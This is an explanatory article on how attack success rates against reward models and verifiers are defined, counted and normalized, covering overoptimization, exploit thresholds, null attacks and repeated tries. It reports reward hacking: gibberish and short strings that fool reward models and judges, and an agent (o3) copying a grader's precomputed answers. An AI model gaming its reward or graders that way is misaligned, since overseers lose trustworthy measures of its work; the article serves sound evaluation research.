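# Attack success rates against reward models: how exploits are counted and how the rates are normalized

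## What is an attack on a reward model, and what does its success rate measure?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores responses to a prompt and stands in for human judgment. Developers of language models use its scores to train a chatbot or to pick the best of several answers. An attack on a reward model is a search for bad responses that get a high score. The attack success rate is the share of prompts (in some papers, of individual attempts) on which the search finds one. The rate varies widely with the attack method. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports rates from 0 to 100 percent for different attacks in a single experimental setting with 128 prompts.

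### How a reward model learns, and how optimization goes wrong

The usual training data are pairs. For a prompt *x*, annotators read two responses and mark the one they prefer, *y_w*, over the one they reject, *y_l*. The reward model *R*, normally a language model refitted to output a single number, learns to give the preferred response the higher score. Training does this by minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss, which takes its name from a 1952 model of paired comparisons:

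$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

The logistic function σ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that annotators prefer *y_w*, and 𝔼 is the average over the dataset. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent and a loss of 0.69. If *y_w* scores two points higher, the probability is 88 percent and the loss is 0.13. Only the difference enters the formula, so adding ten points to every score would not change the loss. A score of 30 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what scores the same reward model gives to ordinary responses. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) addressed this by shifting each reward model's scores so that the unoptimized language model's responses averaged zero.

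That unoptimized language model is the reference policy (in reinforcement learning, a "policy" is whatever chooses the outputs), and its ordinary responses set the baseline. A developer can raise the average score through reinforcement learning, usually with a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of responses has moved from that of the reference policy. The developer can also draw *n* responses and keep the highest-scoring one, which is called best-of-n. Both methods use only the reward model's score, called the proxy score. The gold score is the measure of true quality used to check the proxy score, and it can come from a human, a stronger model, or an exact answer key.

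Gao and colleagues measured how the two scores come apart. Human labels are expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the human. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, on which they trained smaller proxy reward models, and they then optimized language models against the proxies. The gold score first rose and later fell. For best-of-n they found that the gain in gold score followed

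$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back to nothing at twice that distance. They fitted the formula on *n* up to 1,000 and then tested it at *n* up to 60,000, so it was a real prediction. The name for the falling part of the curve is overoptimization. Over that stretch, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out, the proxy score almost always goes on improving, so a developer who watches only the proxy score has no sign that anything is wrong.

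This experiment compares two models and involves no humans, but *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had already found the same pattern when people judged the summaries. Optimizing against a learned reward model first improved the summaries and eventually made them worse.

More preference data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) argues this from the assumption that every possible response has an independent gold score. A dataset of *M* comparisons then covers at most 2*M* responses and carries no information about the rest, whose expected quality is just the average. An optimizer can therefore gain no more than the best covered response offers, and the expected maximum of 2*M* random draws grows only like the square root of log *M*. A limit *K* on the KL divergence separately caps the gain at a level that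 grows like √*K*, so the achievable improvement scales roughly as √min{log *M*, *K*}. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by a factor of about 1.4. Independence is a strong assumption, since real reward models generalize from one response to similar ones. The law still closely fitted the paper's experiments (R² of 97 to 99 percent), which used gold scores from a 70-billion-parameter model and up to 300,000 comparisons.

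### Why accuracy on preference pairs misses this

Developers mostly judge reward models by accuracy, which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines as agreement with the true reward on which of two responses is better. Benchmarks measure this on a fixed list of pairs of ordinary responses. During training, however, the reward model has to score whatever the current policy writes, and the policy is moving towards high scores. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) builds the same limit into its theory by assuming that the learned reward is close to the true one on samples from the reference policy, because those resemble the reward model's training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward hacking (when the policy finds high-scoring responses that fail the intended aim) as a shift into regions that the preference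 data barely constrain.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it. Reward models with similar accuracy led to different policies.

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) report a much starker case in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. Their target, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models. They trained a language model by reinforcement learning on the target's scores, but passed everything it wrote through a fixed random scramble of the vocabulary, so the target received nonsense made up of repeated programming terms, scraps of several languages and stray punctuation. After training, all 800 responses to 100 test prompts scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. The nonsense scored 43.78 on average,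 and the GPT-5 answers scored 17.48.

In the control runs, sequences of random tokens averaged a score of −3.42, and none of them beat GPT-5. The scrambled responses succeeded 1.125 percent of the time before training. This reward model therefore does give arbitrary junk low scores. Adding random gibberish to the benchmark would not have exposed its failures, because random draws almost never reach them, while a search guided by the model's scores will.

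### How this differs from fooling an image classifier

The best-known attacks in machine learning are on image classifiers. An attacker takes a photograph that the classifier labels correctly and changes the pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the classifier gives it a different label. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that this is only one of many possible sets of rules for an attack. They ordered attackers by what each may submit, from an indistinguishable change to a given image, through changes that preserve its content, to any input at all.

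In attacks on image classifiers, the limit on the size of the change also means that nobody has to judge the altered picture again. If it still looks like the same cat, "cat" is still the right answer.

An attack on a reward model normally has no such original, because the prompt is fixed and the attacker may write anything in reply. The gibberish responses in Zhang and colleagues' work, for example, are not small alterations of any answer, good or bad. Whether the reward model has failed therefore depends on the response's actual quality, which only a gold score can settle. A tester may still restrict the attacker, for instance by requiring the response to be readable, but meeting that requirement doesn't show whether the response is bad.

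A reward model's score is also meaningful only in comparison with another score, so Bukharin and colleagues define a successful attack by a pair of responses to one prompt. The reward model must score the first response higher, while the second has the higher gold score. The next section covers the counting rule, including how far apart the scores must be. They tested two older attacks that make small changes to a response. One of them, Textfooler, swaps words for synonyms. It met the basic definition on 18.8 percent of test prompts, but on none when they also required a gold score near the bottom of the range for ordinary responses. Their own attack, which trains a language model to write bad responses from scratch, succeeded on every test prompt under both rules. Part of the gap must come from the older attacks' design, since they were built for weaker models and a different task. But a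 gap is also to be expected because a decent answer is usually still decent after a few words are replaced with synonyms.

Zhang and colleagues counted a response as a success if the reward model scored it above GPT-5's answer. They did not use a gold score to check that the response was worse, which they took as obvious. That is reasonable for pages of scrambled tokens, but the same count applied to readable responses would include some that are simply better than GPT-5's. *Position* (2025), which argues that adversarial machine learning has made no progress on language models, says that such problems have become harder to define and evaluate than the old ones with small perturbations. The need to judge every response separately is a good example of this difficulty.

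### Agents that cheat are a different measurement

Benchmarks of "reward hacking" in agents (language models that use tools such as a command line to carry out tasks) report a different rate with a similar name, which is how often the agent cheats. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks in which shortcuts were available. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file of the grader's precomputed answers and copied it. Exploit rates ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

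All 13 models faced the same kinds of task with the same loopholes, so the spread in their rates reflects how readily they use them. Even if a model's rate is zero, the loopholes are still there for another agent to use. In an attack on a reward model, the tester builds the attacker to exploit whatever it can, so the attack tests whether the scorer can be exploited. Success is also defined differently. Thaman scores correctness and cheating separately, so a run can be both correct and exploitative, whereas a good response can't count as an exploit of a reward model.

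Agent benchmarks also differ among themselves in what they measure. According to Thaman, ImpossibleBench sets coding tasks that have no honest solution, so any pass is a cheat, whereas all of Thaman's own tasks can be solved honestly. Averaging rates from such benchmarks, with or without attack rates on reward models, would not estimate any well-defined quantity. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on evaluation and safety, avoids numerical comparisons between papers wherever a difference in protocol changes the quantity being estimated.

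### The success rate as an estimate

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines what quantity an attack success rate estimates. The paper is about jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a chatbot to comply with harmful requests, but its framework also applies to attacks on reward models. Suppose one jailbreak succeeds on 65 percent of attempts and another on 40 percent. The first did better in those runs, but calling it the better method is a claim about prompts and attempts nobody has tried. For that claim, each percentage is only an estimate of the estimand, which here is the probability that an attack would succeed over the whole population of cases one has in mind.

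For a reward model one can write the estimand as

$$\alpha = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\, s(x, y_k) = 1 \ \text{ for at least one } k \le K \,\big]$$

where *y*₁ to *y_K* are the responses that the attacker produces for prompt *x* under stated conditions *C*. Four choices go into it.

The success criterion *s* equals 1 when the response is an exploit, meaning it has a high proxy score but low gold quality. In the original framework, *s* is an ideal verdict that the tester cannot normally observe, and a judge (a person or a model) approximates it. For a reward model, the tester can read the proxy score exactly, so only the gold quality is uncertain.

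*D* is the distribution of prompts, which for jailbreaks are harmful requests. For a reward model, the natural choice is the prompts on which people will use it for training or selection. Papers use different prompts, with little discussion of the choice. Zhang and colleagues tested on 100 curated prompts from NoveltyBench, a benchmark of varied responses, and Bukharin and colleagues tested on prompts from HelpSteer2, a preference dataset.

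The conditions *C* cover what the attacker knows and may do. Zhang and colleagues let their attacker see the target's scores but not its internal workings, set no penalty on KL divergence and capped responses at 2,048 tokens. Bukharin and colleagues' attacker also used a second reward model and looked for responses on which the two models disagreed. Without conditions, the estimand would be of little use. Some absurd, high-scoring response probably exists for nearly every prompt, so an attacker with unlimited search would succeed nearly 100 percent of the time against every reward model. Gilmer and colleagues similarly argue that the rules in security research should leave neither side a practical strategy that always wins.

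The success rate also depends on the rule for aggregating attempts. The formula above counts a prompt as broken if any of *K* attempts works, so success gets easier as *K* grows. Another option is to count each response separately. Zhang and colleagues report both rates for the same data against a second target, built on the Qwen model. Of 800 responses, 743 succeeded (92.9 percent), and 94 of 100 prompts had at least one success in eight attempts. The two rates are close here because nearly every attempt worked, but they can differ widely for a weaker attack.

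Chouldechova and colleagues then give two conditions that together suffice for a meaningful comparison of two rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the estimands are worth comparing. Their example of a failure is a drug trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, which would be uninformative at any sample size. Among attacks on reward models, Zhang and colleagues report a rate of 97.6 percent for the milder of their two scrambles, and Bukharin and colleagues report over 80 percent against three other leading reward models. These rates do not show that the first target is weaker, because the first rate counts single responses that outscore GPT-5, with no judge of quality, while the second counts pairs on which a judge disagrees with the reward model.

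The second condition, measurement validity, is that the experiment estimates the quantity it claims to. Unsuitable prompts can make the estimate invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten "harmful" prompts about political activity from a large jailbreak study and found only one where answering would clearly break the policy in question. Judge errors can also make the estimate invalid, because two equally exploitable reward models will look different if the judge errs more often on one model's exploits.

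Using an identical procedure on two reward models is neither sufficient nor necessary for a valid comparison. If one model's developer trained it on the test's texts, the test no longer measures the same thing for both models. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate why procedures may need to differ with the example of toxic speech in Canada, where a fair comparison needs one definition but different tests in English and French. Similarly, two attackers, each trained against its own reward model, will write quite different responses, but their success rates can still estimate the same quantity.

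## When does a high-scoring response count as an exploit?

To count as an exploit, a response must have both a high proxy score and low gold quality, but papers set different thresholds for each. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) compares 500 good responses with 500 exploits, all with proxy scores above 0.85. The good responses averaged 0.91 and the exploits 0.89, so nobody could identify these exploits by their proxy scores. These averages don't measure how often the reward model fails, because selecting only scores above 0.85 guarantees a small gap. GPT-4, which judged the text alone, gave the good responses an average of 0.78 and the exploits 0.34.

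### Comparing two responses

Under the pairwise rule of Bukharin and colleagues, an attack succeeds when the reward model and the gold score rank two responses to a prompt in opposite orders:

$$R(x,y_1) > R(x,y_2) \quad\text{and}\quad R_{\text{gold}}(x,y_1) < R_{\text{gold}}(x,y_2)$$

Here *y*₁ is the attack response, and *y*₂ is usually an ordinary response from the reference policy. Only the order of the scores matters, so the rule works for any reward model, whatever its scale. The judge of quality only has to decide which response is better, so the rule suits human judges, who can compare two answers without agreeing on what a 7 out of 10 means.

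Some benchmarks report how often attacks fail rather than how often they succeed. *HARVE* (2026) gives the share of pairs on which a reward model correctly prefers the good response to the hacked one. Eight open reward models averaged between 67.53 and 84.07 percent, which corresponds to attack success rates of about 32 to 16 percent. Some individual results were much worse. On a category of attack called hedge stripping, one of the eight models preferred the good response on only 21.43 percent of pairs.

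The definition of an exploit must also specify how to count ties. *HARVE* counts a tie against the reward model, while the strict inequality above counts it as a failed attack. Continuous scores rarely tie, but scores from a judge that grades from 1 to 5 often do, and the two conventions could then give quite different rates.

Under the pairwise rule, a disagreement of any size counts as a full success. This includes a case where the reward model scores *y*₁ a hundredth of a point above *y*₂ and the gold score is a hundredth higher for *y*₂. Bukharin and colleagues noticed that two similar responses can meet the rule by chance, so they introduced a stricter one.

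A flip also doesn't show which of the two responses the reward model scored wrongly. Suppose ordinary responses to a prompt score 2.0 on average, and the reward model gives a poor response 1.0 and an excellent one 0.5. The pair counts as a successful attack, but the reward model's mistake was scoring the excellent response too low. The poor response scores below average, so optimization would not favor it.

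### Measuring scores against ordinary responses

A rule that requires a high score needs a threshold, but no raw score can serve as the threshold for two different reward models, because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary and their spread varies between models. A model that fits its training pairs more confidently produces larger gaps between the scores of different responses.

Even scores that all lie between 0 and 1 can mean different things. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) attacked process reward models, which score each step of a solution to a mathematics problem. The Skywork models estimate the chance that the solution will succeed, and the last step's score is used as the total. The Qwen model looks for the first wrong step, and the lowest step score is used as the total. Before any attack, flawed solutions to 2024 competition problems averaged 0.237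 on the smaller Skywork model and 0.658 on the Qwen model. The Qwen average would already exceed a shared threshold of 0.5.

The usual remedy is a z-score, which expresses a score as a number of standard deviations above or below the reference policy's average:

$$z_R(x,y) = \frac{R(x,y) - \mu_R(x)}{\sigma_R(x)}$$

The mean μ and the standard deviation σ come from the reference policy's ordinary responses to the prompt. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by a positive number, leaves *z* unchanged. The stricter rule of Bukharin and colleagues sets one threshold on each score:

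$$z_R(x,y) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad z_{\text{gold}}(x,y) < -1.96$$

To count as an exploit, a response must get a reward model score above the average for ordinary responses and a gold score far below average. The paper describes the second condition as the bottom 5 percent of ordinary responses, but its cutoff of −1.96 standard deviations marks the bottom 2.5 percent of a normal distribution. The 5 percent figure is the total for both tails, below −1.96 and above +1.96. The cutoff for the bottom 5 percent alone would be −1.645. The rule is therefore stricter than described, so the error can't have inflated the paper's success rates.

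Gold scores need not follow a normal distribution, and then even 2.5 percent is only approximate. The extreme case is an exact answer key, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the reference policy answers correctly with probability *p*, the mean is *p*, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1−*p*)), and a wrong answer has

$$z_{\text{gold}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

A wrong answer's z-score is below −1.96 only when *p*, the fraction of the time the reference policy gets the prompt right, is above about 0.79. When *p* is 0.7, a wrong answer has a z-score of −1.53, so no response could count as an exploit. The strict rule therefore suits graded gold scores. With an answer key, it is better to simply require a wrong answer.

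Percentiles don't require the assumption that scores are normally distributed. A tester can rank the attack response among the reference policy's responses and require, say, a proxy score in the top half and a gold score in the bottom 2.5 percent. The result stays the same under any transformation that preserves the order of the scores, even one that squeezes high scores together and would change a z-score. Percentiles do require more sampling, because a tester needs at least 40 reference responses per prompt for one response to make up 2.5 percent of the sample. And if an exploit's score falls outside the range of the reference sample, its percentile doesn't show by how much.

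The threshold on the proxy score is lenient, because about half of all ordinary responses are above average. The right level depends on how developers will use the reward model. Many reinforcement learning methods compare each response with a group of others to the same prompt. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, point out that such training makes a pattern more common when the judge accepts it more often than the group's average. A threshold at the reference average suits this use, at least early in training. Best-of-n calls for a higher threshold. With 16 samples and normally distributed scores, the best ordinary response averages about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, so an exploit at +0.1 would almost never win.

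### A worked example

Suppose the reference policy's responses average 2.0 on the proxy score and 0 on the gold score, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. The pairwise rule compares each attack response with a reference response that has a proxy score of 2.0 and a gold score of 0.

| Attempt | Proxy score | Gold score | Proxy z | Gold z | Pairwise rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
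| A | 2.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | success | no |
| B | 4.0 | −2.5 | +2.0 | −2.5 | success | success |
| C | 4.0 | 0.5 | +2.0 | +0.5 | no | no |
| D | 1.5 | −3.0 | −0.5 | −3.0 | no | no |
| E | 3.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | success | no |

The pairwise rule counts three of the five attempts as successes (60 percent), and the strict rule counts one (20 percent). Attempt A is almost an ordinary response, and only the pairwise rule counts it. Attempt C has a very high proxy score but is better than the reference response, so it isn't an exploit. Attempt D is the worst of the five responses, and the reward model correctly gives it a low score.

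Attempt E is the hard case because it is clearly worse than an ordinary response but not bad enough for the strict rule, and its proxy score is high enough for an optimizer to favor it. A reward model that consistently rewarded such responses would do real damage in training, yet its strict success rate could be zero. The strict rule works well for finding gross failures, but it will miss a mild, persistent bias, such as one towards padding.

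Which attempts count also depends on the reference policy. Suppose a weaker policy's responses average 1.0 on the proxy score and −1.0 on the gold score, with the same standard deviations. The lower proxy average makes the strict rule's first condition easier to meet, but the lower gold average makes the second harder, because the response must be bad even by a weak model's standards. Attempt B no longer counts, since its gold z-score rises to −1.5. Attempt D now does, with a proxy z-score of +0.5 and a gold z-score of −2.0, so the total is still one. With a stronger reference policy that averages 3.0 on the proxy score and 1.0 on the gold score, attempts B and E both count and the total rises to two.

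### What the two rules gave in Adv-RM

Bukharin and colleagues applied both rules in a synthetic setting where, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a large reward model replaced the human. This model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, provided the gold score. They used it to relabel the preference pairs in HelpSteer2, then trained smaller reward models on the new labels, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The attack used two of these smaller models, which differed only in the random seed for the order of the training data. The attacker, Adv-RM, which also started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, targeted one and used the other for a second score.

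They compared it with four other sources of attack responses:

- Textfooler swaps words for synonyms.
- StyleAdv has a language model rewrite the response in a different style, such as Shakespearean English or biblical prose.
- RRM takes a response written for another prompt.
- The over-optimized policy is an ordinary language model that they trained on the target's scores for 150 steps, three times as long as was best for its quality.

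The table gives their success rates in percent. The paper describes the sample as 128 HelpSteer2 prompts.

| Attack | Training prompts, pairwise | Training prompts, strict | Test prompts, pairwise | Test prompts, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | 99.31 | 92.91 | 100 | 100 |
| Textfooler | 9.57 | 0 | 18.8 | 0 |
| Over-optimized policy | 8.31 | 2.85 | 7.59 | 1.34 |
| StyleAdv | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
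| RRM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The choice of rule makes no difference to Adv-RM's rate on test prompts, because its responses are bad enough to count as exploits under either rule. Textfooler's rate falls to zero under the strict rule, since none of its altered responses met both conditions. The over-optimized policy's rate falls from 7.59 to 1.34 percent, which is plausible because Bukharin and colleagues report that this policy often wrote good responses with minor quirks such as excessive formatting.

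The methods did not have equal chances of producing an exploit. Adv-RM wrote four responses per prompt, and the researchers kept the one on which the two reward models disagreed most. Textfooler produced 50 variants per prompt according to the main text and 100 according to the appendix, and the researchers kept the one with the largest gain in proxy score. The second rule favors large proxy gains whether or not the response has become worse.

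What the rates count is also not entirely clear. A rate of 7.59 percent would be 9.7 prompts out of 128, so the row for the over-optimized policy must have a different denominator, perhaps several responses per prompt. Ulurmak and Kurban ask anyone who reports exploit rates to state the unit of analysis and the rule for what counts as an exploit, and this table shows why both are necessary.

In the real setting, the targets were three leading reward models: a Skywork model with 27 billion parameters and two Nemotron models with 70 billion and 340 billion. Human annotators and two language models, Llama 405B and DeepSeek-R1, judged which response was better. Bukharin and colleagues used only the pairwise rule here, because computing a z-score requires a distribution of gold scores, which judges who only rank two responses don't provide. The language-model judges saw each pair in both orders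 and had to prefer the same response both times, and the annotators could mark two responses as similar in quality. Unclear cases therefore did not count as successes. The rates vary a good deal with the judge and are not comparable with the strict rates from the synthetic setting.

### Fixed thresholds and yes-or-no verdicts

A threshold on the raw score is fine when the score has a fixed meaning. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models to write programs and scored each program by the share of tests it passed. The proxy score came from an incomplete set of tests with known loopholes, and the gold score came from the complete set. They call a program a hack if it scores at least 0.8 on the proxy tests and below 0.1 on the gold tests. A score of 0.8 means four-fifths of the tests for every program, so the threshold doesn't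 require a reference policy.

Programs that pass the proxy tests and score between 0.1 and 0.8 on the gold tests are classed separately from hacks, as "narrow-honest". These are partly correct solutions that happen to satisfy a weak test. Their share rose during training before hacking became common. A single cutoff at 0.8 would have counted all of them as hacks and dated the start of hacking too early.

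*RubricArmor* (2026) defines its quality threshold in words. The proxy score comes from a verifier that checks a response against a rubric (a list of criteria), and an exploit must get full marks. The attacker must also name a defect in the response, and a separate judge must confirm that the defect exists and substantially lowers the quality. This suits open-ended writing, where a numerical gold score may mean little but a reader can check a specific complaint. The attack success rate will depend on how the judge interprets "substantially".

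Many reward models for mathematics and other checkable tasks give only a yes or a no. They are usually called verifiers, and they compare a response with a reference answer *a*\*. If *V* = 1 means that the verifier accepts the response, the natural measure is the false-positive rate:

$$\text{FPR} = \Pr\big[\,V(x,y,a^*) = 1 \;\big|\; y \text{ is wrong}\,\big]$$

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, define the attack success rate as the share of an attacker's wrong answers that a model accepts. They wrote 13 types of worthless answer, such as a lone bracket or a claim that the answer is correct, and tried them on 471 problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted one type, answer explanations, 77.9 percent of the time. Counting every accepted answer as an exploit works well here because the answers are clearly worthless, so nobody has to judge their quality.

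The same name also refers to the share of ordinary wrong answers that a verifier accepts, which can be far from its acceptance rate on an attacker's chosen strings. Wording matters even within one type of attack, as Lyu and colleagues found that the rate for a particular string could differ from the average for its type by up to 67 percentage points.

A study that tests several strings must also choose how to combine their results. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested ten responses that contained no answer, including a colon and the phrase "Thought process:". On questions from many subjects, Qwen2.5-72B accepted these responses 51.4 percent of the time on average, and the most successful one 70.5 percent of the time. An attacker who could try all ten on each question would succeed on at least 70.5 percent of questions, and probably on more.

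A false-positive rate doesn't measure how often wrong answers occur. Lyu and colleagues measure exploitation during training, so they divide by all of the policy's outputs. Their exploitation rate for a pattern is the share of 200 outputs that show the pattern, are wrong, and get past the judge. They subtract the rate at the start of training so that the judge's initial errors don't count as hacking. They record exploitation only after a rise of at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks.

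In the worked example, the rate depends on the denominator. Suppose the reward model accepts every response with a proxy score of 3.0 or more, and a gold score below 0 means a wrong answer. Four of the five attempts are wrong, and the reward model accepts two of them (B and E). The false-positive rate is therefore 50 percent, but accepted wrong answers make up only 40 percent of all attempts. The gap is much larger when a policy almost never produces the pattern. Before any special training, only 19 of 174,760 responses from the policy of Lyu and colleagues matched any of their 14 patterns, so even a judge that accepted all 19 would have had an exploitation rate close to zero.

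### Average score inflation

Some papers report how much an attack raises the average proxy score:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[R(x_i, y_i^{\text{attack}}) - R(x_i, y_i^{\text{original}})\big]$$

An average score is not a success rate, because it doesn't count successful attacks. Tiwari and colleagues nevertheless present average scores under the heading "Attack Success & Transfer". They searched for a 100-token string that would raise the scores of flawed solutions, then added it to eight solutions not used in the search. The average score from the smaller Skywork model rose from 0.305 to 0.924. Since scores can't exceed 1, the attack almost certainly worked on nearly all eight.

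Smaller changes are harder to interpret. With 50 tokens, the larger Skywork model's average score rose by 0.070. Each of the eight scores may have risen by 0.07, which would hardly matter, or one may have risen by 0.56 while the others did not change. A success rate with a threshold would distinguish these cases.

An average score also does not indicate response quality unless the tester has fixed that quality beforehand, as Tiwari and colleagues did by starting from flawed solutions. In the worked example, the five attempts have an average proxy score of 3.02, which is 1.02 above the reference average. Attempt C adds as much to this increase as attempt B, although C is a good response.

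*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) tests an attack on a language-model judge that grades from 1 to 5, using responses that a benchmark marks as the worse of two. The attack raised the average grade from 2.68 to 4.16, and the share of responses graded 4 or 5 from 37.7 to 80.9 percent. That share depends on where the threshold is set. Without the attack, 50.9 percent of the responses got at least a 3, and only 9.4 percent got a 5. Some of the high grades may be fair, since the worse of two responses can still be good.

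Average inflation is useful for comparing attacks on a single reward model, especially in small experiments, because it uses the size of each score change. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the reference policy's scores would put different reward models on a common scale, but it wouldn't give the share of prompts on which an attack works.

### Good responses that score too low

Reward models also make the opposite error. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, include both in their definition of failure. They start from a pair in a preference dataset, with a preferred response *y*₊ and a rejected one *y*₋, and produce a variant of each, *y*₊′ and *y*₋′. The reward model fails if

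$$R(x,y_+') < R(x,y_-) \quad\text{or}\quad R(x,y_+) < R(x,y_-')$$

The first inequality means that a good variant scores below the bad original, and the second means that a bad variant scores above the good original. A failure counts only if the good variant is still good or the bad variant is still bad. For example, if a variant of a harmless answer has become harmful, a low score is correct. GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 checked this.

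For verifiers, Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give a formula for the combined effect of the two errors. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts and ρ⁻ the share of correct responses that it rejects. A correct response then earns an average reward of 1 − ρ⁻ and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference between them is what a policy can learn from:

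$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

The formula treats the two errors as interchangeable, but they have different effects in practice. In one code-generation experiment in the survey, the trained model scored 20.8 without errors. With random errors and *J* fixed at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. The difference is much larger when a policy can trigger the false acceptances at will. In an arithmetic experiment, the verifier accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python", and the policy's accuracy fell to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with a clean verifier.

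A combined failure rate would hide the difference between accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model verifier that accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of correct ones, and a reward model for mathematics with corresponding rates of 2.0 and 39.2 percent. On a balanced set of right and wrong answers, their overall error rates would be about 25 and 21 percent. The figures come from different test sets, so they don't rank the two models. But someone looking for undeserved rewards would plainly find more opportunities with the first model.

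An attack success rate should leave out good responses with low scores, because an optimizer that searches for high scores does not select them. These false rejections still do harm during training. Huang and colleagues found that rule-based verifiers rejected about 14 percent of correct answers on average, mostly because of their format, and the share grew as the models writing the answers became stronger. False rejections can also teach a policy odd behavior. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker rejected answers in English, and the policy learned to answer in Chinese. Their reporting protocol includes the rates of both false acceptances and false rejections, measured on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

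An attacker who wants to suppress good responses, for instance in a system that ranks answers, aims for low scores. Reversing the signs in the strict rule lets it measure this attack. A success then requires a proxy z-score below 0 and a gold z-score above 1.96.

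## How many successes would appear by chance or through repeated tries?

Even when nobody is attacking, a counting rule will label some responses as exploits, because the reward model and the gold score sometimes disagree about ordinary responses. The noise floor is the success rate without an attack, measured with the same rule and the same number of tries. An attack success rate of 30 percent is strong evidence that the attack works if the floor is 2 percent, but no evidence if the floor is also 30 percent.

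### Measuring the floor with a null attack

To measure how many successes appear by chance, a tester draws ordinary responses from the reference policy and scores them as if an attacker had written them. This null attack uses the same prompts, judge and counting rule as the real attack.

Suppose a reward model agrees with the gold score on 85 percent of ordinary response pairs, with no ties. A tester draws two responses to a prompt at random and treats one as the attack. The reward model and the gold score disagree on 15 percent of such pairs. In half of those, the reward model prefers the supposed attack, which counts as a success under the pairwise rule. The success rate expected by chance is therefore 7.5 percent. If the attacker can see the reward model's scores first and label the higher-scoring response as the attack, every disagreement counts as a success, and the chance rate is 15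 percent.

Bukharin and colleagues report that their over-optimized policy met the pairwise rule on 7.59 percent of test prompts. They give no null attack for comparison. If their reward model agreed with the gold score on 85 percent of ordinary pairs, one random response per prompt would have met the rule about as often.

The strict rule produces far fewer successes by chance than the pairwise rule. If gold scores are normally distributed, only 2.5 percent of ordinary responses have a low enough gold score. Even if the reward model's scores had no relation to quality, only half of those responses would also have an above-average proxy score, so the chance success rate for one try would be 1.25 percent. With 85 percent agreement and normal scores, it would be less than one in a million. Real scores rarely follow a normal distribution that closely, but chance is still a far smaller problem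 for the strict rule.

This assumes that the tester knows the mean and standard deviation of ordinary scores for each prompt. With only eight reference responses per prompt, both estimates are rough, and about 5 percent of new ordinary responses would fall below the gold cutoff instead of 2.5 percent. A null attack's success rate already includes this error, as long as the baseline was set using other responses.

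### What repeated tries do

Most attackers get several tries at each prompt. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in *k* tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each independent try succeeds with probability *p* = 7.5 percent, the chance of at least one success is 27 percent in four tries and 98 percent in 50. With 50 tries, an attacker who only samples ordinary responses would "break" nearly every prompt, even though the reward model is no worse than before.

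A paper should state whether its rate is attempt-level (the share of all responses that succeed) or prompt-level (the share of prompts with at least one success). More tries per prompt can only raise the prompt-level rate, but they don't systematically change the attempt-level rate. Zhang and colleagues' untrained attacker had an attempt-level rate of 1.125 percent, which would be 9 responses out of 800. With eight tries on each of 100 prompts, those nine successes could have come from as few as two prompts or as many as nine, which puts the prompt-level floor (the rate without training) between 2 and 9 percent.

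Real tries are not independent across a whole test. Under the pairwise rule, the tester often compares every try with the same reference response. Many tries will succeed if the reward model underrates that response, and few will if the model overrates it. Prompts also differ in *p*. A reward model may judge answers to a simple factual question almost perfectly and answers to a hard legal question little better than chance.

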